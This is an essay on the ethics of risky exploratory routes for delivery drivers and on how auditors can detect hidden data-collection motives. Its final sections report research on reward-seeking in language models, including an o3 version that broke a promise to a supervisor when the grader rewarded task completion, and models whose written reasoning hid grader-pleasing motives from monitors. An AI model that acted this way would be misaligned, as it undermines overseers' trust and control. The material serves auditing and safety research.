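*Aggregation* is the view that many small gains can outweigh one person's large loss. Governments rely on it when they decide which roads to make safer, and they use the *value of a statistical life* to express the gains and losses in money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. US transport officials have used a similar value in recent years, and they count a serious injury as roughly a tenth of a death. Much of the evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs.

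On those figures, the first driver's risk costs $1.3 million × 0.0001 = $130. If an hour is worth $20, the 3,998 minutes saved are worth about $1,333, roughly ten times the cost. With fewer than 98 later trips, the cost would exceed the benefit. If the danger were death instead of serious injury, the cost would be $1,300, only just below the benefit.

Aggregation is stricter when it includes risk as well as time. A dispatcher that counts only minutes will explore a road for the sake of a single later trip, while one that also counted $130 for the risk would leave many quiet roads unexplored.

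The calculation's weak point is that it takes its price for risk from the wages people receive for accepting extra danger at work. The $130 estimates what the driver would want for taking the risk, but it doesn't require anyone to pay her.

Another argument for exploring is that people already run risks nobody has measured. Meyer, in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*, uses *A/B illusion* to mean the habit of objecting to an experiment while accepting an untested policy that someone powerful imposes on everyone. In her example, a chief executive wants employees to save more for retirement. Few people would object if the executive sent all of them the usual letter, or sent all of them a new one on a hunch. People should therefore not be outraged if the executive sends each letter to half the employees to find out which one helps.

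The argument doesn't fit the two-road example, because the dispatcher knows the old road well. It would fit better if nobody had ever kept crash records for the old road. Taking the old road as usual would then also expose drivers to an unknown danger, and comparing the two roads could protect them.

Meyer limits the argument to low-risk tests on people who stand to benefit from the results. A commuter might qualify, but a visitor passing through would not. It must also be impossible to get valid results with consent, so convenience is not a reason to skip it. Employees who knew about the two letters, for example, might save differently. Drivers who knew that a road was untested might drive more carefully and slightly distort the travel times, but that is a poor reason not to warn them of a hazard.

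### The rules for research on people

The Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979, sets out three principles for research on human subjects. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to reduce harm and weigh any remaining harm against the benefits, and justice requires them to choose their subjects fairly. US rules let ethics boards waive consent for some studies, provided that the risk is *minimal*, meaning that the possible harms are no more likely or serious than those of ordinary life or routine examinations.

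A courier who ran a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious injury on each of 20 trips a day, 250 days a year, would have a 39 percent chance of serious injury within the year, much higher than in ordinary life. A board could compare the trip with the courier's own working day instead of an average person's, but that would allow more risk for people whose jobs are already dangerous.

In 2007 David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed the *net-risks test* for studies that mix treatment with research. It also suits a delivery that is also an experiment. The board compares each procedure with what the participant could have had instead. If the procedure is worse for her, the difference is a net risk. The researchers must reduce it as far as they can, keep it low, and show that the knowledge is worth it. The board then checks that the study's total net risk is not excessive.

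The delivery doesn't count in favour of the new road, since the driver could make it by the known one. Her net risk is therefore the 2 minutes and the whole 1 in 10,000. The company would first have to reduce that risk, perhaps by calling the highway authority or sending her in daylight. It would then need her consent and a reason to want the knowledge. Saving four minutes on a parcel delivery is a modest reason, but saving them on the drive to a hospital would be a much better one, even at the same risk.

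Meyer thinks this tradition draws the line in the wrong place. She cites Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Belmont Report, for the view that the report's distinction between research and ordinary practice has overprotected research subjects and underprotected patients. The old road with no crash records would be a case of underprotection. But Meyer also accepts that some innovations, like new drugs, need small, closely monitored trials before general use, and she notes that participants in those trials have almost always given informed consent. A first trip past unmarked hazards looks more like an early drug trial than a letter about savings.

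Similar questions arise when companies test self-driving cars in public. *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology* (Mollen, 2024) discusses unequal treatment and regulatory arbitrage (moving an activity to wherever the rules are weaker). A company could also come under weaker rules without relocating, by describing an experiment as routine service.

### What each person could object to

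Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, doesn't allow losses to different people to be added together. It holds that an action is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each person can object to a rule only on her own behalf. If a thousand people would each lose 4 minutes, their small objections don't combine into a large one.

*Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* summarises Rahul Kumar's version as the view that one person wrongs another by failing to treat her as someone with the standing to be owed a justification. A driver whose app hides why it chose her road could have this complaint even if she arrives safely.

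Contractualists disagree about how to count risks. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines *ex ante* contractualism as the view that favours the action that satisfies the strongest individual claim, measured by what each person can expect before anyone knows the outcome. Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) is a leading defence of this view, and Kumar holds a similar one.

Suppose that each of the 1,000 later trips has a different driver. Each of them can expect to save 4 minutes. If H is how bad a serious injury is, in minutes, the first driver's objection is weaker than theirs only when

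2 + 0.0001 × H < 4

so H would have to be below 20,000 minutes, or about 14 days. Almost any serious injury is worse than that, so the dispatcher should not send her. A million later drivers would make no difference.

If one regular driver instead makes all 1,000 later trips, that driver can expect to save all 4,000 minutes, and the threshold returns to 76 years.

The answer also changes if the dispatcher draws lots. Before the draw, each of the 1,001 drivers can expect to save just under 4 minutes in return for a 1 in 10 million risk of serious injury. The threshold is again 76 years, and nobody has a strong objection. But the road is no safer, and once the dispatcher draws a name, that driver faces the full 1 in 10,000 risk. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, objects that ex ante views give moral weight to irrelevant information about who someone is. On such a view, a dispatcher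 could make a forbidden trip acceptable by not finding out whose turn is next.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* recommends judging outcomes *ex post*, by how people end up. A driver's injury would then outweigh someone else's 10 minutes. But ex post views can forbid too much. If the known road injures one driver in 100,000, then 100,000 ordinary deliveries have a 63 percent chance of injuring someone, and no customer's parcel matters as much as that injury. Suikkanen proposes an ex post view that counts both the injuries that happen and the risks people have to live with.

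*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* argues for discounting a person's complaint by the objective risk instead of by what anyone knows. This matters for exploration because much of the danger on a new road comes from things nobody has checked. Suppose one new road in 10,000 has a rotten bridge that will collapse under the first van. The driver sent there is almost certain to get hurt, so her complaint keeps nearly its full strength, even though the dispatcher could only have put the risk at one in 10,000. If the danger were instead a rockfall with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting her, her complaint would shrink to a ten-thousandth of its strength. On this view, a company that sends drivers down thousands of unchecked roads can't easily justify each trip by its small average risk, because some of those drivers may face near-certain harm.

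### A fair exchange of risks

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, starts from the presumption that people have a right not to be exposed to danger. Nobody could drive if this right had no exceptions. Hansson allows an exception if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that also works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers accept the danger from one another's cars on roughly these terms.

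A first driver who never comes back fails to meet the condition, because she takes the risk and gets nothing. A rota could satisfy it. Suppose that 50 couriers share 50 new roads over a year. Each makes the first trip on one road, and each later drives every road 20 times, so every road gets the same 1,000 later trips as before. Each courier then saves

50 × 20 × 4 − 2 = 3,998 minutes

of her own time, almost 67 hours, in return for one exposure to a 1 in 10,000 risk. The total gain per road is the same as when strangers receive it, but now each person who takes the risk also gets a share.

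The rota would stop being fair if the dispatcher gave most of the first trips to newcomers, as the schemes that rely on uninformed drivers would tend to do. A courier who made her risky trip in January and left in February would also lose out. And if the company pays by the hour and fills the time saved with more orders, the benefit goes to the company or its customers, not the couriers.

### Who keeps the saved time

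The table applies the four positions to the two roads, using the ex ante version of contractualism. The danger and the 3,998 minutes are the same in every row.

| Who gains | Adding up | Research ethics | Ex ante contractualism | Hansson's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first driver, on her own later trips | Yes | Yes, with her consent | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 other drivers, one trip each | Yes | Only with consent and a good enough reason | No, unless something makes up for her risk | No, unless they take turns |
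| 1,000 customers, one delivery each | Yes | Only with consent and a good enough reason | No, unless something makes up for her risk | No, unless she benefits in another way |
| Only the company | Yes, if profit counts in full | Hard to justify | Depends on who receives the profit | No, unless the company shares the gain |

Research ethics is strict in the last row because knowledge a company keeps to itself does little for anyone else. *Mutual Benefit* (2024) makes the related argument that self-driving car companies owe the public some immediate benefit if they use public roads and put the public at risk to develop private intellectual property, and that sharing the cars' data could provide that benefit. A dispatcher's company could similarly publish each hazard its drivers find, so that other firms' drivers can avoid it too.

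When only the company gains, ex ante contractualism oddly makes the answer depend on how many people share the profit. If one owner receives the whole $1,333, that person's claim looks stronger than the driver's objection to a risk valued at $130. If 10,000 shareholders split the profit, each gets 13 cents and the driver's objection is stronger. Contractualists could reply that $1,333 matters little to a rich owner, who could easily pay the driver out of it.

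### Consent and hazard pay

Paying the driver changes several of these answers. If she receives $130 for the risk and 67 cents for her 2 minutes, she breaks even by the valuation above, and about $1,200 of the gain is left for everyone else. The payment comes to 13 cents per later trip. Aggregation doesn't require the payment, since moving money between people leaves the total unchanged. But the driver's objection under ex ante contractualism would largely disappear, and a slightly higher payment would also give her the advantage Hansson asks for.

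Ethics boards generally treat payment as a way to recruit people, not as a benefit that offsets a study's risks. Employers, however, routinely offer higher wages for dangerous work. A courier on an exploratory delivery is both a worker and a research subject, so whether pay can offset the courier's risk depends on which set of rules the company applies.

The price someone accepts also depends on their other options. A driver with savings might ask for $130, while one behind on the rent might take $10. At $13 million per life, the $10 offered for glacier photographs on RentAHuman would cover a 1 in 1.3 million risk of death and leave nothing for the worker's time.

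Refusing a trip can also cost a courier money. Suppose turning down an exploratory trip costs her $30 in later orders because the software favours couriers who accept every trip. She will then accept $100 for a risk she would otherwise want $130 to take, and the company will have a record of her consent. To judge that consent, an outsider would need to know how much refusing would have cost her.

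Very high pay raises the opposite worry, that people will ignore a danger they would otherwise take seriously. A company could deal with both problems by setting a standard rate based on the size of the risk, paying it to everyone, and describing the known hazards before anyone accepts. A standard rate would also remove the incentive to look for whoever will take the risk for the least money.

The company could instead pay after an injury. Giving $130 to each of 10,000 first drivers costs the same, on average, as giving $1.3 million to the one who gets hurt, but the difference to her is enormous. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive reasonable compensation for the harm they suffer. If she accepted a fair gamble, it is hard to say what complaint that theory leaves her.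 *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* considers whether being at risk is itself a harm. If it is, many more actions would call for compensation, and the 9,999 drivers who arrived safely might have a claim too.

Neither consent nor pay covers other people on the road, such as Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

### Dividing the exploration between groups

A dispatcher that serves several groups of drivers also has to decide how much each group should explore. Raghavan and colleagues describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and show that one group's trips can change how much another group explores.

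In one example, two bridges lead to the same destination. Ninety-five percent of drivers can use only the upper bridge. Of the other 5 percent, 19 in 20 can use only the lower bridge, and the rest can use either. An upper-confidence-bound program soon has plenty of data on the upper bridge, so it sends the drivers who can use either bridge over the lower one to learn more about it. If the program served only the 5 percent, it would have more data on the lower bridge and would send those same drivers over the upper one.

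The majority's data therefore hurts these drivers if the upper bridge is faster and helps them if it is slower. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always achieve the better of these two results. The possible harm is small, however, because the gap between the bridges in their example shrinks as the number of trips grows. With a million trips, about 2,500 drivers have a choice, and each wrong choice makes a trip worse by a thousandth of the difference between the best and worst possible trips. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) call the example somewhat pathological. They show that if the gap stays fixed, the harm becomes negligible in the long run compared with the ordinary losses from learning.

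*Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares someone who explores alone with someone who free rides by watching. The explorer's total loss grows at least with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, while the watcher's loss stays below a fixed limit. The watcher doesn't need to see the results, as long as the explorer does well overall and the watcher can count how often the explorer picks each option. For example, a delivery company could learn which road is faster by counting a rival's vans at a junction. Free riding is harder when people's circumstances differ, because the watcher needs to know both the explorer's circumstances and the results.

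A central dispatcher can unintentionally create free riders. Suppose half of its drivers, group A, usually take a road that scores 0.5, and the other half, group B, take one that scores 0.7. Both groups can reach an untested road that will turn out to score 0. Each trial of it loses 0.5 with a driver from group A and 0.7 with one from group B, so the plan with the smallest total loss sends only group A. Baek and Farias proved more generally that, for a standard class of problems, in the long run any policy that minimises total regret leaves the group whose best option is worst no better off than if it had learned alone. A version of the upper confidence bound produces this outcome automatically.

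They propose dividing the exploration as the economist John Nash divided the gains from a bargain. The dispatcher chooses the split that maximises

log u_A + log u_B

where u is how much less a group loses than it would have lost by learning alone. If either group gains nothing, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the rule never picks that split when one that helps both groups is available.

*Ethical Bandits* (Rombach, Liberali and Li, 2025) compares this *proportional* rule with two others in a program that chooses which articles to display. The *utilitarian* rule maximises the total, and the *egalitarian* rule does as much as possible for whoever gets least. The table applies all three to the drivers, using Baek and Farias's formulas. Each loss is a multiple of the natural logarithm of the number of trips.

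| Rule | Group B's share of the exploring | Group A's loss | Group B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group learns alone | – | 4.00 | 2.86 | 6.86 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Proportional | 26% | 2.98 | 1.43 | 4.41 |
| Egalitarian | 30% | 2.81 | 1.67 | 4.48 |

The proportional rule reduces group A's loss by a quarter and raises the total loss by a tenth. In Baek and Farias's simulation of the same example, the total loss was only 4.7 percent higher after 3,000 trips. The number of exploratory trips is the same under all three sharing rules, so if every such trip is equally dangerous, a fairer division causes no additional injuries.

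Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies up to tenfold between people. They used the records to calculate how much patients of three races would have lost while a program learned the doses. Under the policy with the smallest total loss, one group bore 90 percent of it. The bargaining rule cut that group's loss by about a quarter and raised the total by only 1 percent. In randomly generated problems with 50 groups, the rule typically gave up 1.5 percent of the benefit of learning together, but in problems designed to be lopsided it gave up about half.

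These are losses of reward, so a dispatcher would need to count injury as a loss too before using the method to distribute danger. The dispatcher would also need to know which group each driver belongs to. Rombach and colleagues argue that banning the use of sensitive data can make discrimination worse, and they suggest giving the program only weights calculated from that data.

The utilitarian result has the same cause as the problem with hazard pay. In both cases, the people with the worst alternatives end up doing the exploring. Group A's drivers give up the least by exploring because their usual road is bad, and the poorest courier accepts the lowest pay because her other options are bad.

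### Principles written for online experiments

Bird and colleagues' three requirements for autonomous experiments, described at the start, take their names from the Belmont Report. A 2023 framework for online experiments, published in Minds and Machines, instead uses four principles from medical ethics: autonomy, fairness, avoiding harm, and doing good. Bird and colleagues treat beneficence as minimising risk to users. The newer framework also gives companies a light duty to promote users' welfare, so a safe but pointless experiment would be harder to defend under it.

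Bird and colleagues differ more from the 2023 framework over fairness. They ask for a fair distribution of risk, which a rota of first drivers could provide. The 2023 framework recommends assigning people at random, but under that framework a test is also unfair when there is clear evidence that one option is better for them. The new road is more dangerous and has only a 40 percent chance of being faster, so choosing drivers at random would not be enough to make the test fair.

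The 2023 framework gives priority to consent when a company changes an algorithm in ways users can't see, as happens with most routing software. It also suggests paying participants when a review finds significant risks, and including both insiders and outsiders on the review board. It doesn't rank its principles in a fixed order, and it presents this as an advantage because priorities can vary with the circumstances. Two boards could therefore apply it carefully to the same road and reach different conclusions.

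Bird and colleagues also noted that some common safeguards are hard to apply to autonomous experiments. A board can review a plan to compare two letters, but a learning dispatcher chooses each trial itself, perhaps thousands of times a day. The board would instead have to approve limits on what the dispatcher may try, such as a cap on risk, and check afterwards that it stayed within them.

### Where the positions agree

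All four positions rule out a trip that can't improve anyone's decision, however much information the system gains. They also rule out sending a person to learn what a phone call or a drone could show equally well, and exploring further once the dispatcher has its answer. Each position requires someone to estimate the danger beforehand, which a dispatcher with no harm term never does. None gives the company a good reason to keep a hazard from other drivers once one driver has found it.

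These views disagree less about concealment than they first appear to. Research ethics and Hansson's condition give little support to hiding the purpose of a dangerous trip, and Kumar's version of contractualism treats the lack of justification as a wrong in itself. Aggregation, which adds up gains and losses across people, could allow concealment if telling the driver would stop a trip worth $1,333 to others. But a company that expects to gain that much can tell her the purpose and offer her $130. If she and other well-informed drivers who are free to refuse all reject every offer the gains could cover, $130 was probably too low an estimate of the risk, and aggregation may not justify the trip either.

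## How to detect an undisclosed data-collection motive

A company can pay a driver for an exploratory trip only if it admits that the trip is exploratory. If it doesn't admit this, someone else has to find out. By definition, an assignment has a data-collection motive if the system would have chosen differently had it been unable to keep or use the resulting data. The company's engineers can approximate that comparison, but outsiders have to collect many assignments and work out which explanation fits them.

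A single trip can't show whether an app chose a route to collect data. The app may send a driver down a little-used road to collect data about it, or because of an accident on the usual road. The amount of data from the trip doesn't show the motive either, since a road chosen only for its speed can yield just as much.

### Matched requests

The simplest test for outsiders is to compare requests that differ only in how much recent data the system has on one of the options. Suppose volunteers ask an app for directions in many places where a side road is slightly slower than the usual road. The app has data from plenty of recent trips on the side road in half of these places and from hardly any in the other half. If it recommends the side road to 2 percent of volunteers where it has plenty of data and to 5 percent where it has little, it could be sending people there to gather data.

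To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent level of significance, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 590

requests, or about 1,180 in all. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80 percent. Even then, the evidence consists of about 30 side-road recommendations in one group against 12 in the other. Telling 2 percent from 10 percent would take only about 135 requests per group, while telling it from 3 percent would take about 3,800.

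The formula assumes that requests are independent. If each volunteer sends 20 requests, and answers to the same volunteer have a correlation of 0.05, the auditor has to multiply the sample size by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which brings it to about 1,150 requests per group. Repeating the test in many cities also produces false alarms. Even with no exploration in any city, 20 separate tests have a 64 percent chance of at least one significant result.

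Volunteers can ask a navigation app for a route without driving it, so the test needn't put anyone at risk. Finding good matches is harder, because outsiders rarely know how many records an app has for a road, and roads with few records usually differ in other ways too. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017) describes the same problem in experiments on people. Participants learn only about the options they choose, and they tend to choose the better ones, so after a few rounds the options with little data are mostly the ones that look bad. In a dispatcher's records, a low estimate for a road can similarly hide an exploration bonus, because the dispatcher rarely chooses that road even with the bonus.

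An auditor could test whether a navigation app favors roads it lacks data on by randomly choosing which roads it gets data from. For example, the auditor could pair similar quiet roads, toss a coin to choose one from each pair, and have volunteers drive it for two weeks with the app on. If the app then recommends the undriven roads more often across many pairs, their lack of data is a likely cause. The volunteers' trips would also change the app's travel-time estimates, but over enough pairs the roads that turn out faster than expected should roughly balance the slower ones. The auditor would have to choose roads with a good safety record so that the test doesn't itself put people at risk to gather data.

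### Changing how many later trips could benefit

Information is worth more when more decisions remain to use it in. Psychologists use this fact to detect exploration in people, in an experiment called the *horizon task*. Robert Wilson and colleagues introduced it in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014).

Participants play a series of short games with two slot machines, whose payouts vary around averages the participants don't know. The experimenter tells them which machine to use for the first four plays of each game, so that they see either two results from each machine or one from one and three from the other. They then get either one free choice or six. The experimenter compares the first free choice in one-choice and six-choice games. Participants have the same kind of information in both, but someone with only one choice left has no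 reason to pick a machine in order to learn about it.

Participants with six choices favoured the little-known machine more, and their choices were also more erratic. The usual model of the task separates these effects. When one machine is better known and pays D points more on average so far, the probability of choosing the little-known one is

1 / (1 + exp((D − A) / σ))

where A is an information bonus and σ is the amount of noise in the choice. Suppose D is 4 and σ is 8. With no bonus, participants choose the little-known machine 38 percent of the time. A bonus of 8 points raises this to 62 percent. Doubling the noise instead raises it only to 44 percent, and no amount of noise can bring it above 50. If people choose a worse-looking option more than half the time because it is unfamiliar, randomness alone can't explain it.

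The two effects can also change separately. When Zajkowski and colleagues used magnetic pulses to inhibit an area at the front of the brain, the information bonus in the six-choice games fell by about 4.8 points, while the noise hardly changed. A test that measures only a preference for unfamiliar places could therefore miss a system that explores at random.

*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found both effects again in data from 1,392 participants. The standard model correctly predicted 81 percent of first free choices in the one-choice games but only 73 percent in the six-choice games. The gap was about the same size with neural networks, which can pick up much subtler patterns. Participants' choices also became easier to predict as the six-choice games went on and fewer choices remained that new information could improve. An auditor with a long record of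 a dispatcher's assignments could look for the same pattern.

To adapt the task to roads, an auditor needs two similar situations that differ in how useful the data will be later. The auditor could compare a temporary bypass on its last day with a new road that will stay open. If the dispatcher in the two-road example calculates the value of information, it sends the first driver down the new road when even one more trip will follow, and down the known road when none will. If it sent her down the new road to avoid traffic, the number of later trips would make no difference.

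That comparison rules out many innocent explanations. According to *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, the one-choice games control for how much each participant likes or dislikes ambiguity in general. Similarly, an app that prefers quiet roads for a reason unrelated to collecting data should still prefer them on the bypass's last day.

A positive result would be good evidence of a motive, but a negative one wouldn't rule it out. Thompson sampling and the textbook upper confidence bound ignore how many trips remain, so they would explore the bypass as readily on its last day as on its first. The test also works only if the dispatcher knows when the road will close, which outsiders may be unable to check.

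The test is easier with an AI agent, because an experimenter can tell the agent how many deliveries are left. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran the horizon task on language models, though its aim was to see how well they could stand in for human participants. A version with simulated couriers would need only new instructions and a set of invented roads.

### Sending the same request many times

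If many people send an identical request at the same moment and get different answers, neither the timing nor the wording can explain the difference. *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025) describes how volunteers used this method in September 2025 to test the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative ran the study with Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union.

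In five tests of three Safeway and two Target shops, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products in their online baskets at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. They chose in-store pickup where possible so that delivery couldn't affect the price. Of the 437 people who took part, 193 sent complete and correct records.

Instacart showed different people different prices for 74 percent of the products, with up to five prices for a single item. For those products, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and basket totals varied by about 7 percent. At a Target store in Saint Paul, nearly everyone fell into one of seven groups whose members saw the same price for each item in the basket, a pattern that glitches are unlikely to produce.

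The researchers then checked the shoppers' age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart, and found that none of these explained the differences. Instacart said that it assigned customers to the price tests at random, without using personal or demographic data, and that the tests helped shops learn what matters to customers. It also said that most customers saw the standard price. The company ended the programme in December, after the study came out, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

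The screenshots showed only that prices varied. The evidence of a motive came from the company's marketing, in which it had told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that small price changes across many shops would produce useful data. Without these statements, the volunteers would have had trouble ruling out a scheme that simply charged some people more.

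Each of the five tests had about 39 usable records. That was plenty when Instacart was varying most prices, but it would be too few for a navigation app that explores on one trip in fifty. With 39 requests, the chance that at least one is exploratory is only 55 percent, and raising it to 95 percent takes 149 requests.

Comparing the answers to identical requests can also miss data collection that isn't random. Luo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people unknowingly played the same slot-machine game twice. Some of their odd choices were the same both times, so those choices weren't random. An upper-confidence-bound program also gives identical requests the same answer. If it sends all 39 volunteers down the unfamiliar road to gather data, their screenshots will match.

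Couriers can't run this form of the test because a dispatcher gives each order to only one person. They have to compare similar orders instead, which brings back the problem of finding good matches. An AI agent is much easier to test because a tester can start a hundred copies of it with the same instructions in the same simulated city.

### What workers can learn together

Couriers collect useful evidence as they work, so their pooled records could replace the volunteers' requests. Suppose one job offer in 100 can be matched with a similar offer in an area with more or less data. Getting 1,180 usable offers would then require 118,000 offers, which 100 couriers who each receive 20 a day would collect in 59 working days. The couriers would also have to record the offers they turn down. If they tend to refuse unfamiliar districts, a record of only completed trips would understate how much the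 dispatcher explores.

The couriers would still see only part of what the company sees. If they make 2 percent of its trips, a district with 50 recent trips has a 36 percent chance of being missing from their records. They might then treat a district the company knows well as unfamiliar. This mistake usually makes real exploration harder to detect, because it mixes the two groups the test compares.

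Access requests could fill the gap if workers asked for more than their own location history. The most useful items would be the alternatives the dispatcher scored for each order, the scores, and the number of recent records behind each score. The law determines how much of this a company must hand over.

In *Time to deliver answers*, Privacy International's open letter to Just Eat Takeaway, Uber and Deliveroo in January 2025, 12 organisations asked for a public register of the algorithms that manage workers, an explanation with every algorithmic decision, and permission for workers, their representatives and public interest groups to test the algorithms. Testing would help most in detecting a data-collection motive, because an explanation such as "this order suited your location" can be true even of an exploratory trip. A worker's representative who could submit invented orders to a copy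 of the dispatcher could run all 1,180 requests in an afternoon without sending anyone on a trip.

### Looking inside the software

An auditor with access to the dispatcher's logs may not need statistics. If the logs record the probability of each possible assignment at the moment of choice, the auditor can see directly that a side road had a 5 percent chance of being assigned where data was scarce and a 2 percent chance elsewhere.

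Logging probabilities isn't enough for every system, though. In the earlier example of three districts, the upper confidence bound algorithm sends the next driver to district C with probability 1, which looks in the log like a confident choice of the best district. The log also has to record each district's average and exploration bonus separately, which would show that C had a lower average than A and was chosen because of its bonus.

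An auditor can also read the system's objective. An exploration bonus or a reward for information gain is an obvious sign of a data-collection motive. Training the system on the results of later trips as well as the present one is a less obvious sign, because it can teach the system to explore. The causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues can show whether there is any path from returned data to the reward. If there is, the auditor still has to find out what the system does.

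The most direct test is a *replay*. Engineers save the dispatcher's complete state just before an assignment, run the same request again with the data return switched off, and see whether the assignment changes.

It is easy to switch off the wrong thing. An upper-confidence-bound program adds its bonus whether or not anybody saves the result of the trip, so blocking the database leaves the assignment unchanged and seems to clear it. The engineers have to remove the parts of the program that are useful only for learning. For an upper confidence bound, they set the bonus to zero. In the earlier example with a busy and a quiet district, the scores are

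with the bonus: busy 0.90 + 0.04 = 0.94, quiet 0.50 + 1.36 = 1.86

without it: busy 0.90, quiet 0.50

so the assignment moves from the quiet district to the busy one, and the trip had a data-collection motive. For epsilon-greedy choice, the engineers set ε to zero, and for Thompson sampling they replace the random draws with averages. A program that plans several trips ahead has to plan as if it will never see the result.

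A replay must not switch off too much. A dispatcher needs its drivers' locations to avoid sending them all down the same road, and a rota needs a record of whose turn it was. If the replay deletes these records too, assignments will change for reasons unrelated to learning about a place.

When the dispatcher chooses at random, one replay isn't enough, but the engineers can run each request many times and compare the probabilities. With Thompson sampling, district C gets the next driver 18 percent of the time. It never does when the program uses averages, so all of C's trips in that example are exploratory.

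### Changing what an agent believes

Replay works less well with a trained agent. There is no bonus to set to zero, and switching off the storage has no effect if the agent still acts as though the data will be kept. The experimenter has to convince the agent that the data will not be kept. It is easy to say so in the instructions, but a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test.

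*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for a similar problem. During training, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. The model may learn to do what users want, or it may learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want. Similarly, if a new road is best for both the driver and data collection, a dispatcher that picks it for the driver's benefit is just as hard to tell from one that picks it for the data.

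The method trains two copies of the model on large collections of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and research papers. One copy's documents describe a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same tasks. The documents never describe how an AI behaves, so the copies can't simply imitate behavior they have read about.

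Højmark and colleagues set three requirements. The training should change only the intended belief, the model should act on that belief and not just recite it, and the two parties in the documents should want opposite things. In early experiments with only one party, models that learned its preferences often assumed that others shared them, which made their motives impossible to separate.

If R(G, not U) is the rate at which the model uses a given style when the grader prefers it and users don't, and R(U, not G) is the rate when users prefer it and the grader doesn't, the measure is

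Δ = logit R(G, not U) − logit R(U, not G)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. Using the logit keeps the measure from shrinking when one rate is already close to 0 or 100 percent.

The researchers first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders, respectively. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The method also detected a change in a model another group had trained to cheat on coding tests. The difference in how often that model followed the grader's preferred style, averaged over the comparisons with the grader, rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

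They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the work. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 percent when they stated that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one.

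Højmark and colleagues write that the method could measure other tendencies, but it has not been tried with beliefs about whether data is kept. In the simplest version, one copy of a dispatching agent would learn that the company stores the results of every trip and uses them to plan later ones, and the other would learn that the company deletes them after delivery. If the first copy assigned more simulated drivers to unfamiliar roads than the second, its choices would depend on whether the data is kept, which is the test in the definition.

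A copy that believes the data will be deleted might change its behaviour for other reasons. For example, it might conclude that the company cares a great deal about privacy and become more cautious in general, or that nobody will check its work and become careless. A better design would follow the original method and give the two copies opposite beliefs. The agent would choose between two equally unfamiliar roads, north and south of a river. One copy would learn that the company keeps data from the north bank and deletes data from the south, and the other would learn the reverse. General caution would then affect both roads equally. If the agent chose the north road 60 percent of the time when its data was kept and 40 percent when it wasn't, Δ would be about 0.8.

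The extension would need its own checks. Experimenters could train one agent to collect data and another to ignore it, then see whether the test could distinguish them. They could also include a belief that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the company's vans, just as Højmark and colleagues included an invented European law on coding style.

Some limits of the original method would also apply here. Getting the documents right took many attempts, so finding no effect may only mean that the training failed. The models sometimes failed to use their new beliefs in complicated tasks, and planning a day's deliveries is more complicated than writing a short program. The training also produces a new model, which might differ from the original in other ways. Only someone who can retrain the agent can use the method, so customers and couriers would depend on the developer or an auditor with similar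 access.

### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. An AI dispatcher that wrote "we have no data for this road, so I'll send someone" would be easy to catch. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning but warn that doing so misses some misbehaviour and may stop working as development methods change.

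Reading a model's written reasoning can miss a hidden motive. On tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39 to 42 percent. In at least 7 percent of transcripts, then, the model acted to suit the grader and its written reasoning gave no sign of it.

A transcript that shows no data-collection motive is weaker evidence that the system has none than it was a year or two ago, because newer models' reasoning is harder to monitor. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. It also says OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

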